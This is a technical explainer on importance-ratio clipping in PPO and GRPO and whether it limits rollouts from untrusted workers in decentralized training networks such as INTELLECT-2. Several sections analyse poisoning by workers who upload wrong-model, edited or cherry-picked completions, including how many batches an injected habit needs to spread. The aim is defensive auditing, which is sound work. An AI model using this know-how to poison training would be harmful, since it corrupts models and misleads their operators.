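# Importance-ratio clipping in PPO and GRPO as a filter on foreign rollouts

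## How PPO and GRPO learn from rollouts, and what makes a rollout foreign

Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) are the usual algorithms for training language models by reinforcement learning. In both, a model generates completions for a set of prompts, a program or a second model scores them, and the trainer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring completions become more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. A rollout is one completion with its score, called the reward. Researchers call the model a policy because it assigns a probability to every next token (a word or piece of a word) given the text so far.

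Generating rollouts often takes more computing than the training itself and is easy to spread over many machines, so some projects let strangers do it. The trainer then learns from text that its own model may not have written. PPO and GRPO both limit how far one batch can move the model. They weight each token by a ratio of two probabilities and clip that ratio, and some versions add a penalty for drifting away from a reference model. Whether these limits also reduce the harm from text of doubtful origin depends on which probabilities go into the ratio.

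### The policy gradient and PPO's ratio

The policy gradient fits on one line:

gradient = average over sampled tokens of A · ∇ log π(token | text before it)

Here π is the policy's probability and A is the advantage, which measures how much better the completion scored than its baseline. A step along this gradient makes tokens with positive advantage more likely and tokens with negative advantage less likely.

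The average is correct only if tokens appear in the batch as often as the policy would produce them. After one step the policy has changed, so the batch is slightly out of date. Discarding it then wastes data, but Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) warned in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* that repeated steps on the same data often lead to "destructively large policy updates".

Importance sampling, a standard statistical correction, repairs the proportions. Suppose the policy that wrote the batch gave some token a probability of 0.20 and the updated policy gives it 0.30. The updated policy would write that token 1.5 times as often, so the token should count 1.5 times. The quantity to maximise becomes r · A, where

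r = π_current(token) / π_old(token)

This r is the PPO ratio. It equals 1 before the first step, when the two policies are identical, and moves away from 1 as training proceeds.

The ratio alone puts no brake on the update, since the trainer can always increase r · A by pushing r further. PPO's answer is the clipped objective:

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

With ε = 0.2, a common setting, the clip range runs from 0.8 to 1.2. Once a token with positive advantage has become 20% more likely than it was, the objective gives no further incentive to raise its probability. The same applies to lowering the probability of a token with negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. Schulman and colleagues compared variants on seven simulated robotics tasks, scaling the scores so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. Clipping at 0.2 averaged 0.82, while the unclipped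 ratio averaged −0.39 because of a very low score on one task. In all of these runs, the policy was learning from its own recent behaviour. The experiments show that clipping keeps such a policy from drifting too far from its data, but they did not test learning from another policy's data.

### GRPO's group advantage

PPO usually gets its baseline from a second network, about as large as the policy, that learns to predict the reward. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced GRPO, which drops this network and instead compares a group of completions that the policy generates for the same prompt. Each completion's advantage is its reward minus the group's mean reward, divided by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and every token in the completion gets that advantage.

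If only the first of four completions to a mathematics question is correct, the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct completion has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each wrong one has an advantage of about −0.58. *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (Shen, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses this population standard deviation; code that divides by n − 1 would give +1.5 and −0.5. If all four completions fail or all four succeed, every advantage is zero and the group provides no learning signal from the rewards.

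Now suppose the fourth completion comes from an outside source and is correct. The rewards become 1, 0, 0 and 1, the mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, and the advantages are +1, −1, −1 and +1. The first completion's advantage has dropped from +1.73 to +1, and those of the two wrong ones have gone from −0.58 to −1. The outside rollout has therefore changed the weight on the other three completions. Deleting its tokens from the loss later does not undo those changes unless the trainer also recomputes the group's mean and standard deviation.

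The GRPO objective puts this advantage into PPO's clipped expression, then averages over the tokens of each completion and over the group. Shen and colleagues describe GRPO as changing only the reward side of PPO and keeping the ratio and the clip, so most of what holds for the clip in one algorithm holds in the other. Many versions of both also include a KL penalty, which discourages the current policy from moving away from a fixed reference policy, usually the model before reinforcement learning.

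### Three policies, two ratios

In these formulas, "old policy" refers to both the policy that generated the rollout and the policy in the denominator of the PPO ratio. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) gives the traditional terms: a behaviour policy generates the data, a target policy is the one being improved, and an algorithm is on-policy when the two are identical. Language-model training requires a third term. The behaviour policy is whatever produced the rollout's tokens, the anchor policy is the frozen policy in the ratio's denominator, which papers write as π_old, and the current policy is the model the trainer is updating.

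Textbook PPO treats the behaviour policy and the anchor policy as the same policy. In Schulman and colleagues' algorithm, the frozen policy, π_old, acts in the environment, the trainer optimises against it for several passes, and then the updated weights replace it. *DeepSeekMath* also draws each group from π_old. The objective assumes that the data came from π_old but doesn't test this. A trainer can compute π_old's probability for any string of tokens, including one that π_old would almost never write.

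Hilton, Cobbe and Schulman (2021), in *Batch size-invariance for policy optimization*, pulled the two roles apart. One job of the old policy is to correct for the source of the data, and for that it has to be the behaviour policy. The other is to limit how fast the policy changes, and any recent policy will serve. Their decoupled objective puts a second ratio in front of the clipped expression:

(π_anchor / π_behaviour) · min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

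The factor in front is the importance weight. To test this, they trained agents on the 16 Procgen benchmark games and held each batch back for a fixed number of iterations before using it. With a single old policy, even slight staleness hurt performance, whether that policy was a recent one or the one that had played the games. With the two roles separated, performance held up until the data was around eight iterations old. Li (2025) describes the same split as two drifts in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, the documentation of an open-source training library. The importance weight corrects the drift from the behaviour policy to the anchor policy, and clipping restrains the drift from the anchor policy to the current policy.

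In this example of the difference, the prompt asks for 7 × 8, and another model wrote the completion "That makes 56". The probabilities in this table are invented, and the current policy has taken one step with a positive advantage.

| Token | Behaviour policy | Anchor policy | Current policy | Importance weight | PPO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| That | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.055 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| makes | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 1.05 |
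| 56 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 1.00 | 1.01 |

All three PPO ratios are well inside the clip range. Before the step they were exactly 1, as they would have been if the anchor policy or a person had written the text. The importance weights, by contrast, show that the anchor policy would open with "That" a tenth as often as the model that wrote the text. The product of the three weights is 0.05, so the anchor policy would write the whole completion a twentieth as often.

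Some trainers put the behaviour policy's probabilities in the denominator of the PPO ratio, which merges the behaviour and anchor columns. The trainer can compute the anchor and current columns with its own weights, but the behaviour column exists only on the machine that generated the text. If that machine belongs to a stranger, the column holds whatever the stranger reports.

### Networks with outside rollout workers

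*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes training a 32-billion-parameter model on rollouts from inference workers, which were outside machines that anyone could contribute. A trusted central cluster ran GRPO, and relay servers sent its latest weights to the workers. Each worker queried a central counter to find which training step still needed rollouts, wrote completions to its assigned questions, and uploaded them with a cryptographic commitment to the model's internal activations. Trusted validators checked a random portion of the uploads. Accepted files went to the trainer, while workers whose files were rejected were penalized and removed from the pool.

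In each round, the trainer collected 4,096 rollouts (16 completions for each of 256 prompts) and took eight optimiser steps on them. Generation used about 4.5 times as much computation as training, which explains the appeal of generating rollouts on other people's hardware.

A second network, grail, has the same layout under different names. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) describes anonymous "miners" who generate rollouts, validators who verify them and set the miners' rewards, and one central trainer. The network exchanges weights and rollouts about every six minutes. The trainer runs without waiting for these exchanges, drawing continuously from a replay buffer that stores rollouts from several past windows. It favors fresher rollouts, and the buffer removes those that are too old. According to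 *grail-v0*, Templar Research's own account of the system, the underlying Bittensor network supplies the identities and incentives.

A worker who is paid per accepted rollout has a reason to produce acceptable rollouts cheaply, even without meaning to harm the model. An attacker who wants to change the model submits rollouts through the same upload. In both designs the trainer and the validators are trusted, so foreign text enters through the rollout file.

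### Kinds of foreign rollout

A foreign rollout is one that the trainer's current policy did not sample. Strictly, this includes even a batch sampled by the trainer's own policy once the first optimiser step has changed that policy. PPO's importance ratio is designed to handle this small discrepancy. Larger discrepancies have several causes, which affect the probabilities in different ways.

Staleness is the most common reason a rollout is foreign. Miahi and Belilovsky define a rollout's off-policy delay as the number of optimiser steps between the weights that generated it and the trainer's current weights. In INTELLECT-2, sending out new weights took 14 minutes on average, so workers used weights from two or more training steps earlier. Jaghouar and colleagues had first tried delays of up to four steps on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and its reward curve matched that of a run without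 delay, even though their trainer left the behaviour policy out of its ratio. This seems at odds with the Procgen result. A likely reason for the difference is that language-model fine-tuning moves the policy more slowly. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of weights keep the same 16-bit value from one optimiser step to the next. This isn't conclusive, since a few changed weights can still alter a model's output. Still, a delay of a few steps looks mild for language models, and an operator would not want to discard such rollouts.

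Training-inference mismatch arises even without delay, because the software that generates text quickly and the software that trains the model can assign different probabilities to the same text under the same weights. Li lists numerical precision and the choice of software among the causes. Jaghouar and colleagues found the log-probabilities from vLLM, their generation software, too unstable to use, and recalculated them on the training cluster. So an honest worker with the newest weights still sends rollouts whose importance weights vary around 1, and any check has to tolerate some of that variation.

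Text from another model is a larger departure. A worker can save money by generating with a smaller model or a compressed copy of the right one. Jaghouar and colleagues anticipated that a worker might write the text with a small model and run the large one over it only to produce the proof. A trainer may also have a legitimate reason to use another model's text, such as deliberately mixing in demonstrations from a stronger system.

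The importance weight is doubtful for edited or hand-written text, because a sentence that a person typed has no behaviour probability in any useful sense, and the denominator is just a number that somebody supplied. Editing can also be hard to detect from the trainer's own probabilities, because each token's probability depends on the text before it. The policy may assign fairly high probability to everything after an inserted sentence, so that only the few inserted tokens look unlikely.

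In the last kind, the samples are genuine but selected. A worker runs the correct model with the correct weights, draws many completions and uploads only some of them. If the policy solves a problem 25% of the time, a worker who draws eight completions for each upload and sends a correct one whenever there is one will deliver correct answers about 90% of the time (1 − 0.75⁸). Each token has an importance weight of 1, but the uploads as a set misrepresent the policy. INTELLECT-2 prevented a related trick, picking easy questions, by assigning questions with a seed built from the worker's address and its count of submissions. A worker could still choose among its completions for those questions. Selection can also happen without hostile intent, as when the INTELLECT-2 trainer itself kept requesting rollouts until it had a full batch with non-zero advantages.

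### What would count as a filter

A rule filters foreign text if it gives that text less influence on the weights than the policy's own text would have had with the same advantage, and does so because of the text's origin. A clip that applies the same 20% limit to every token is not a filter in this sense, because it restricts foreign text no more than any other text. A rule that discounts improbable tokens comes closer, but it also discounts the policy's own rare choices, since the policy samples a token with probability 0.05 one time in twenty. Such a rule filters only to the extent that improbability tracks origin, which it does not do at all for selected samples.

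An operator does not want to keep out every foreign rollout, because a trainer in a network like INTELLECT-2 that discarded all stale or numerically mismatched rollouts would have very little left to learn from. Anyone who runs or audits such a trainer therefore needs to know which kinds of foreign rollout its loss holds back, and what it would take to stop the harmful ones that get through.

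## Find out whose probabilities are in the denominator

The source of the denominator in the PPO ratio varies by trainer, and the usual symbol, π_old, does not show which source was used. Some trainers recompute the probabilities with their own weights, some use the probabilities supplied with the rollout, and some keep both and correct for the gap between them. An operator should check which method the trainer uses before looking at clip ranges or masks, because a ratio with a recomputed denominator contains no information about who wrote the text.

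This example compares the designs on one token. A worker ran the wrong model, which gave the token a probability of 0.5. The trainer's model gives the same token a probability of 0.001. The clip range is 0.8 to 1.2.

### The trainer recomputes the anchor

Before the first update on a batch, the trainer runs its own model over each completion and stores the log-probability of every token. (Software works with logarithms here, and subtracting two of them is the same as dividing the probabilities.) The stored number becomes the denominator. When the first update begins, the weights are still the same, so the model gives the token the same probability again:

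r = 0.001 / 0.001 = 1

This calculation doesn't use the worker's 0.5. The numerator and denominator both depend only on the trainer's weights and the text, so the ratio is 1 regardless of where the token came from.

The clip does nothing at a ratio of 1. The gradient of r there is ∇π / π = ∇ log π, so the update is A · ∇ log π, the plain policy gradient at full weight. The trainer learns from the token as if its own policy had sampled it, although that policy would do so only once in a thousand tries.

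With one optimiser step per batch of completions, the ratio stays at 1 and the clip never applies. Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the source code of the GRPO trainer in the open-source library TRL, has a comment to this effect. The old and current log-probabilities are equal in this case, so the code skips calculating the old ones separately and divides by a "detached" copy of the current probability, which has the same value but is treated as a constant in the gradient calculation. The ratio is therefore 1 but still has a gradient. The library's documentation, Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, gives the loss for this case without a clip.

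With several updates per batch, the ratio changes. If the first few updates raise the example token's probability from 0.001 to 0.0011, its ratio is 1.1. At 0.0012 the ratio is 1.2, and further increases no longer raise the clipped objective.

The ratio can differ slightly from 1 at the first update for reasons unrelated to the behaviour policy. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, can give the same text two different probabilities. The anchor policy may also differ from the weights at the start of the batch. Hilton and colleagues tried a moving average of recent weights as the anchor, so the ratio starts close to 1 but not exactly at 1.

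### What INTELLECT-2's clip measured

INTELLECT-2 is the clearest case of a recomputed anchor in a network with outside workers. Its trainer calculated the denominator with its own weights at the start of the optimisation step. Jaghouar and colleagues chose this because vLLM's log-probabilities were unstable and because verl, the training library they used as a reference, did the same. They describe the delay between generation and training as "transparent to the trainer". The ratio also gave the trainer no way to tell which model had written a rollout.

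The trainer split each round's 4,096 rollouts across eight optimiser steps of 512, using each rollout once. If the anchor stayed fixed for the whole round, a rollout's exposure to the clip depended on which step used it. The first 512 rollouts would have had a ratio of 1 on every token, so neither the clip at ε = 0.2 nor the team's additional upper limit of 4 for tokens with negative advantage could have affected them. For the last 512, the ratio would have reflected the seven earlier steps.

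The workers' weights were at least two rounds old, which is about sixteen optimiser steps. The clipped ratio measured only how far the policy had drifted during the current round, so it left out both that gap and any difference between the assigned model and the one a worker ran.

Jaghouar and colleagues' observations fit this reading. In their larger models, the share of clipped tokens and the size of the gradients rose steadily during training. They attributed the increase in clipping to growing differences in the model's outputs between consecutive optimiser steps. Anyone monitoring the clipped share to detect bad uploads would therefore have been measuring the effect of the optimiser's updates.

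The choice was still reasonable because the trainer's clip only had to keep updates stable. The network's validators tested the origin of files before they reached the trainer, so an auditor should credit any filtering to those tests.

### The worker reports the log-probabilities

In the second design, the worker uploads the log-probability that its model gave each token during sampling, and the trainer divides by the corresponding probability. For the example token, the ratio at the first update is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, so the ratio now depends on which model sampled the token.

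The effect depends on the sign of the advantage. With a positive advantage, PPO's objective takes the unclipped term, and the token's gradient has a weight of 0.002 instead of 1. With a negative advantage, it takes the clipped term, 0.8 · A, which is constant and contributes no gradient. As long as the 0.5 is accurate, the foreign token has little or no effect on this trainer's update.

But the 0.5 comes from the worker being tested, and a comparison can reveal a discrepancy only when its two numbers come from independent sources.

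This objection doesn't apply when the operator runs the generation servers, because the reported probability then comes from the operator's own software. Dividing by it accounts for staleness and numerical differences in one step. It also saves time, because the trainer can skip the extra pass over the text. verl-omni's *Rollout Correction for Diffusion Training (Experimental)* (2026) reports that this pass takes about 20% of each training step, though the figure is for image-generating models and may differ for text.

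Using the generator's probabilities in the denominator can prevent learning even when they are reported accurately. *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (Dirhoussi, Gallouédec et al., 2026) tests a trainer that computes the ratio's denominator from vLLM's log-probabilities. The test task was very easy, since a 0.6-billion-parameter model only had to learn to stop writing immediately, with a reward equal to minus the number of tokens. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model failed to learn this when vLLM calculated in a 16-bit format and the trainer in a 32-bit one.

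The cause was what they call phantom clipping. If two programs compute log-probabilities for a token that differ by 0.25, the ratio can be 1.28, and a token with positive advantage then loses its gradient even though the policy hasn't changed. At the third training step, the trainer with mismatched precision clipped 13.5% of tokens, while the one with matched precision clipped 1.0%. The differences were largest for rare tokens. Widening the clip range until no token could be clipped restored learning, even though the numerical error was still in the ratio. This is good evidence that clipping caused the failure.

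Forcing every ratio to 1 also restored learning. A recomputed anchor does the same at its first update, which removes the noise but also removes clipping's limit on how far the policy can drift. The average divergence between the current policy and the one that wrote the rollouts was about ten times as large as in the run with matched precision. The experiment used one small model and a toy task, so its percentages won't carry over to other trainers. It does show that this design can clip a token because of rounding error, even when the worker that generated it is honest.

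### Decoupled PPO keeps both numbers

Hilton and colleagues' decoupled objective combines the recomputed anchor with the importance weight. In their experiments with stale game data, dividing only by a recent policy made training highly unstable. Dividing only by the behaviour policy slowed learning unnecessarily when the data was slightly stale, although the extra restraint helped when the data was very old.

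For the example token, the importance weight is 0.001 / 0.5 = 0.002, and the PPO ratio at the first update is 1. This table compares the three designs, assuming the worker reported the 0.5 truthfully. The gradient weights are relative to a token the current policy sampled.

| | Recomputed anchor | Worker's number | Both (decoupled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denominator of the PPO ratio | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |
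| PPO ratio at the first update | 1 | 0.002 | 1 |
| Importance weight | none | none | 0.002 |
| Gradient weight, positive advantage | 1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Gradient weight, negative advantage | 1 | 0 | 0.002 |
| Probability at which the clip stops an increase | 0.0012 | 0.6 | 0.0012 |

In the last row, dividing by the worker's probability centres the clip range on 0.5, so the trainer could raise this token from 0.001 to 0.6 before the clip acts. The low weight slows the increase at first, but the weight grows with the token's probability. The decoupled objective centres the clip range on the trainer's own probability of 0.001, so each batch can raise the token only slightly before the clip acts. Without clipping, the two designs would be identical, because the anchor's probability cancels when the importance weight multiplies the PPO ratio.

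The importance weight can also exceed 1. If the worker's model gave a token probability 0.1 and the trainer's model gives it 0.5, the token's weight is 5, which is why implementations cap the weight or add a rejection mask.

In a network of outside workers, the behaviour probability still arrives in the worker's upload, so it is no more trustworthy as a weight in front of the clipped expression than it was inside the ratio. The trainer's own 0.001 is the only probability in the table that no worker can misstate. With a recomputed anchor, the trainer divides that number by itself, so the ratio is 1.

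### What the libraries do by default

verl offers all of these designs. Li calls the three-policy version decoupled mode. In bypass mode, the trainer skips the recomputation and uses the generator's log-probabilities as the anchor. According to verl's source code, bypass mode is off by default, so the trainer recomputes.

By default, verl does not also correct for the behaviour policy. The parameter list in its *训练配置参数与指标说明* gives "false" as the default for collecting log-probabilities during generation, and the importance weight can't be calculated without them. An unmodified verl setup therefore has only a recomputed anchor, like INTELLECT-2. In *Rollout Correction*, Li (2025) calls treating the anchor as the behaviour policy a common mistake, and "mathematically incorrect" whenever the two differ, which he considers typical for language models.

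The same guide recommends bypass mode for speed in its example workflow. Turning it on makes the ratio depend on the generator's probabilities, which it otherwise doesn't use, even though the setting looks like a performance option.

By default, TRL makes one pass over each batch of completions and takes one optimiser step per batch, with ε = 0.2. Every ratio is then 1, so clipping has no effect. The default KL coefficient is zero, so there is no KL penalty either.

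When an operator turns on vLLM for generation, the trainer always recomputes the anchor and multiplies the loss by a separate importance weight, as in decoupled PPO. By default, this weight is the product of the token ratios over the whole completion. The trainer discards completions whose product is above 3 but sets no lower limit. The completion "That makes 56" from the earlier example, with a product of 0.05, would stay in the batch with every token at a twentieth of its normal weight.

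Knowing that a run uses TRL isn't enough to tell whose probabilities are in the denominator. In an ordinary TRL run, the vLLM process belongs to the operator and its log-probabilities are trustworthy. TRL also has an experimental option, `rollout_func`, that lets a user supply a custom generation function, which must return log-probabilities along with the tokens. If that function fetches completions from strangers, the log-probabilities come from strangers too. The asynchronous trainer that Dirhoussi and colleagues studied, another experimental part of TRL, uses the generator's log-probabilities directly in the ratio.

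prime-rl, the library that Prime Intellect built for INTELLECT-2, has since moved away from that run's design. Prime Intellect's *Algorithms*, part of its documentation, gives the default loss as Importance Policy Optimization, which divides the current policy's probability by that of the policy that generated the rollout. An earlier Prime Intellect loss did so too, with an upper limit on the ratio. The current one has no limit on the ratio. Instead, it removes a token from the policy-gradient term when the two probabilities differ by more than 0.1.

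If the report is truthful, the trainer's probability for the example token differs from the reported one by 0.499, so the mask removes the token. But the loss also includes a penalty on the squared logarithm of the ratio, which the mask does not cover in the published formula. This penalty pulls the trainer's probability towards the reported one. At the default coefficient of 0.001, the pull on the example token is 2 × 0.001 × ln(500), or about 0.012, on a scale where a token sampled by the policy itself with an advantage of 1 gets 1. That is small, but it is six times the 0.002 that importance weighting would have given the token without the mask, and it pushes the probability up whether the reward was good or bad.

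prime-rl also checks the source of rollouts in its configuration. It refuses to send completions from a separate, frozen model to the reinforcement learning loss, and allows them only in a loss for imitation. This prevents an honest configuration error, but it can't detect a worker that ran the wrong model, because the check never examines the text.

These are defaults, which a run can override and a new release can change. Auditing a finished model, such as Prime Intellect's later INTELLECT-3, requires the configuration and code version used in its training run.

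### What to look for in the code

The place to start is the line that calculates the PPO ratio, usually the exponential of one log-probability minus another. The second one is the denominator. Its name is a poor guide, since "old" can refer to either policy, so the auditor should trace it back to the line that assigns it. That line will either run the trainer's model over the text or read a value that came with the rollout. These names are useful search terms:

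| Library | Name in the code or settings | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| verl | `bypass_mode` | True puts the generator's numbers in the ratio; false makes the trainer recompute |
| verl | `calculate_log_probs` | If false, the trainer has no generator log-probabilities for an importance weight |
| TRL | `old_per_token_logps` | If it is empty, the code substitutes the current policy and the ratio is 1 |
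| TRL | `vllm_importance_sampling_correction` | If true, and vLLM is on, the loss includes a separate importance weight |
| prime-rl | `inference_logprobs` | The generator's numbers, which the default loss uses as the denominator |

Printing the values from the running program is safer than relying on documentation. TRL's documentation, for instance, lists `sequence_mask` as the default form of vLLM correction in one place but still lists `token_truncate` in another. In verl's bypass mode with the clipped loss, the ratio already includes the generator's probability, so the loss never applies importance weights enabled in the configuration, and they appear only in the logs.

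The next quantity to check is the number of updates per batch, which is the number of rollouts divided by the number in each optimiser step, times the number of passes over the data. For INTELLECT-2, this is 4,096 / 512 × 1 = 8. If there is only one update per batch and the trainer recomputes the anchor, no choice of ε will change the result.

Two measurements can confirm what the code appears to do. The first is the PPO ratio of every token at the first update of a batch. If every ratio is 1, apart from small differences caused by dropout or rounding, the denominator comes from the trainer. If the ratios scatter around 1, it probably comes from the generator, and some tokens may be outside the clip range before the batch has changed the model.

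A ratio of 1 doesn't rule out a separate importance weight elsewhere in the loss. To check for one, the auditor can shift the reported log-probabilities in a saved batch by a small constant, then recompute the loss and its gradient on an isolated copy of the trainer. If neither changes, the update probably doesn't use the reported values. A mask can hide the effect of a small shift, so the test is worth repeating with a larger one. If either changes, some term depends on the worker's reported log-probabilities, and the auditor should find that term before counting it as protection.

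## Work out what clipping does to a foreign token

Once an operator knows which model's probability is in the denominator of the PPO ratio, they can calculate any token's weight in the update from that ratio, the advantage and the clip range alone.

### The gradient in four cases

PPO's objective for one token is

min( r · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The denominator of r is a fixed number, so only the numerator changes as the model learns. The gradient of the ratio is therefore

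∇r = ∇π / π_old = r · ∇ log π

Inside the clip range, the two terms of the objective are equal, and the token contributes r · A · ∇ log π to the update. Its weight is r · A. Outside the range, the weight depends on which term is smaller. If it is r · A, the weight is still r · A. If it is the clipped term, the objective is a constant such as 1.2 · A, which has no gradient, so the weight is zero. This gives four cases:

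- With a positive advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, the clipped term is smaller and the weight is zero.
- With a positive advantage and a ratio below 1 − ε, r · A is smaller and the weight is r · A.
- With a negative advantage and a ratio below 1 − ε, the clipped term is smaller (more negative) and the weight is zero.
- With a negative advantage and a ratio above 1 + ε, r · A is smaller and the weight is r · A, however large r is.

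*KLip-PPO* (Colletti and Holzinger, 2026) derives the same cases and explains the pattern. The clip removes the gradient where the token's probability has already moved in the direction the reward favours, but keeps it where the probability has moved the other way, so the update can correct it.

This table uses INTELLECT-2's settings, with ε = 0.2 and an upper limit δ = 4 for tokens with negative advantage. A token that the current policy has just sampled has a weight of 1 or −1. A negative weight lowers the token's probability.

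| Advantage | PPO ratio | Weight in plain PPO | Weight with δ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| +1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| +1 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.002 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| −1 | 10 | −10 | 0 |

The ratio of 0.002 comes from the earlier example, where the token had a probability of 0.001 under the trainer's model and 0.5 under the wrong model.

### With a truthful denominator, the ratio does the weakening

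If the denominator is the token's true probability under the model that wrote the rollout, the ratio is usually below 1 where the two models disagree, because that model mostly writes tokens it gives a high probability.

In an example with only two possible tokens, the writer gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the current policy gives them 0.1 and 0.9. On average, nine in ten of the writer's tokens then have a ratio r of 0.11, and the rest have a ratio of 9. The mean ratio is exactly 1, as importance sampling requires, but most tokens are far below it. In general, the average of log r over the writer's tokens is never positive, because it equals minus the KL divergence between the two models, a measure of how far their predictions differ that is never negative.

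With a positive advantage, the common token in this example gets a weight of 0.11. The clip limits a rewarded token only when its ratio is above 1.2, so it doesn't cause this reduction. The weight of 0.002 in the table would also be the same with ε at 0.1 or 0.5, or with no clip. The clip affects only the one token in ten with a ratio of 9, whose gradient it removes.

The weakening applies to each token separately. Two competent language models usually agree on much of a text, such as the end of a half-written word or the result of an easy sum, and those tokens keep a weight near 1. In the earlier completion "That makes 56", the trainer would have reduced the weight of "That" to a tenth and left "56" at full weight.

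Under the standard clip, a foreign token with a low ratio and a negative advantage gets no gradient. *Klear-Reasoner* (Su, Pan et al., 2025) replaces that clip with one that keeps a limited gradient for tokens outside the range, because the standard version slowed learning from failed completions. With ε = 0.2, this rule would change the table's entry for an advantage of −1 and a ratio of 0.002 from 0 to −0.8. That may help a model learn from its own failures, but it also gives the foreign token 80% of the weight of the policy's own text. An operator who uses a modified clip should recalculate the table.

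### With a recomputed anchor, an improbable token gets full weight

With a recomputed anchor, the same token starts with a weight of 1, like any other. Even that understates the effect on an improbable token. A language model produces a raw score, or logit, for every possible next token and then converts the scores to probabilities. Su and colleagues write the gradient in terms of these scores:

∇ log π(token) = ∇ score(token) − Σ π(b) · ∇ score(b)

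The sum runs over all possible tokens b, including the sampled one, so the coefficient on the sampled token's own score is 1 − π(token). This is 0.1 for a token with probability 0.9 and 0.999 for a token with probability 0.001. At the same advantage, the push on the improbable token's own score is therefore about ten times as strong.

This is normal for the policy's own rare choices, because they seldom appear in a batch, but another writer can produce the same token in every rollout.

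### A high ratio with a negative advantage

Plain PPO has no upper limit on the ratio when the advantage is negative. A ratio of 10 gives a weight of −10, and a ratio of 100 gives −100. The purpose is to let the policy retreat quickly from bad rollouts. Jaghouar and colleagues found that it also caused sudden jumps in the loss and gradients, which led to collapse, particularly in their larger models. They added the limit δ:

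min( min(r, δ) · A, clip(r, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A )

The limit δ changes nothing for positive advantages, because the clip already acts at a lower ratio. With δ = 4, a token with A = −1 and r = 10 has an objective of −4. This is a constant, so its gradient is zero, and the token is removed from the update instead of having its weight reduced to −4. For tokens with this advantage, the weight goes from −3.9 at a ratio of 3.9 to zero at a ratio of 4.1. Jaghouar and colleagues advise setting δ above 1 + ε so that the policy can still make large moves away from bad rollouts. They report that training became much more stable with the limit.

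Dual-clip PPO (Ye et al., 2020) has the same limit, usually set to 3. For a token with a ratio of 5 and an advantage of −1, *All-Quadrant Bounded Clipping GRPO* (Liu and Chen, 2026) gives −5 for plain PPO, −3 for dual-clip PPO and −1.2 for its own method. These numbers are values of the objective, though the paper calls them updates. By the paper's gradient formula, the gradient weights are −5, 0 and 0.

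The limit is most useful when a worker supplies the denominator. If the worker reports too low a probability, by fault or on purpose, the ratio is too high. For example, if the trainer gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the worker reports 0.01, the ratio is 50. In a failed completion, plain PPO would then push down the probability of a token the policy is likely to produce, with 50 times the normal weight. With δ = 4, the token has no effect on the update, but errors that keep the ratio below 4 still do.

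With a recomputed anchor, only updates made since the start of the batch can produce a high ratio. Liu and Chen measured how often this happens when a 4-billion-parameter model trains on its own rollouts, with four optimiser steps per batch. The mean ratio was 1.0002 and only 0.215% of tokens had ratios above 1.2, but the largest ratio was about 40, so extreme ratios can occur without any foreign text. Of the tokens with nonzero advantage and ratios outside the clip range, 47% had a high ratio and a negative advantage. Completions of at least 1,024 tokens made up 64% of the samples but contained 84% of these cases.

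### How many batches it takes to raise a token

Because the anchor moves with the policy, every new batch starts again from a ratio of 1. If each batch can raise a rewarded token's probability by a factor of 1.2, the number of batches needed to go from 0.001 to 0.5 is

log(0.5 / 0.001) / log(1.2) = 34.1

which means 35 batches. The probability reaches about 0.006 after 10 batches, 0.04 after 20 and 0.24 after 30. Most of the visible change comes at the end, so for the first twenty batches someone reading samples from the model would rarely see the token.

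In one of INTELLECT-2's two main experiments, the trainer needed about 22 minutes for each round, so 35 rounds would take about 13 hours. Clipping slows the change enough for an operator to notice it and stop the run, but doesn't prevent it.

The calculation assumes that the token appears after similar text, with a positive advantage, in every batch. This is unlikely for a single prompt. INTELLECT-2 drew 256 prompts per round from a dataset that held 285,000 tasks before filtering for difficulty, so without that filtering a given prompt would return about once in 1,100 rounds. The figure of 35 applies better to a habit that can appear in answers to many prompts, such as an opening phrase or a style of reasoning.

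A wider clip range shortens the process. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, raises the upper limit to 1.28, which reduces the number of batches to 26. An upper limit of 3, used in one of the experiments described below, reduces it to 6.

The reason for widening the range is that a fixed limit restricts rare tokens most. A factor of 1.2 lets a probability of 0.5 rise to 0.6, but lets one of 0.001 rise only to 0.0012. *BandPO* (2026) criticises fixed limits for cutting off rare but well-rewarded tokens too early. *BAPO* (Xi, Guo and colleagues, 2025) found that tokens with extreme ratios tend to have low probabilities, and that a range of 0.8 to 1.2 blocks most rewarded low-probability tokens from contributing to the update. Su and colleagues noticed that, after the first update on a batch, the clip often removed tokens at important decision points, such as those where the model reconsiders its answer.

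Clipping slows the learning of foreign text, which an operator worried about such text might welcome, but it slows the policy's own discoveries just as much. The proposed remedies would speed up both.

### Why a token can rise faster than the clip range suggests

The factor of 1.2 is an idealisation because the clip acts on gradients, not probabilities. The clip can't act at the first update, so the size of that step depends on the learning rate and the optimiser. If that step doubles a token's probability, the ratio is 2 at the next update and the token contributes no further gradient, but the increase remains.

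The clip doesn't pull the token's probability back towards the anchor either. Colletti and Holzinger prove that PPO's clip has the same gradient as a KL penalty with a separate strength for each token. Where the clip acts, this penalty exactly cancels the token's advantage, so the token gets no push in either direction. Pulling the probability back would take a stronger penalty.

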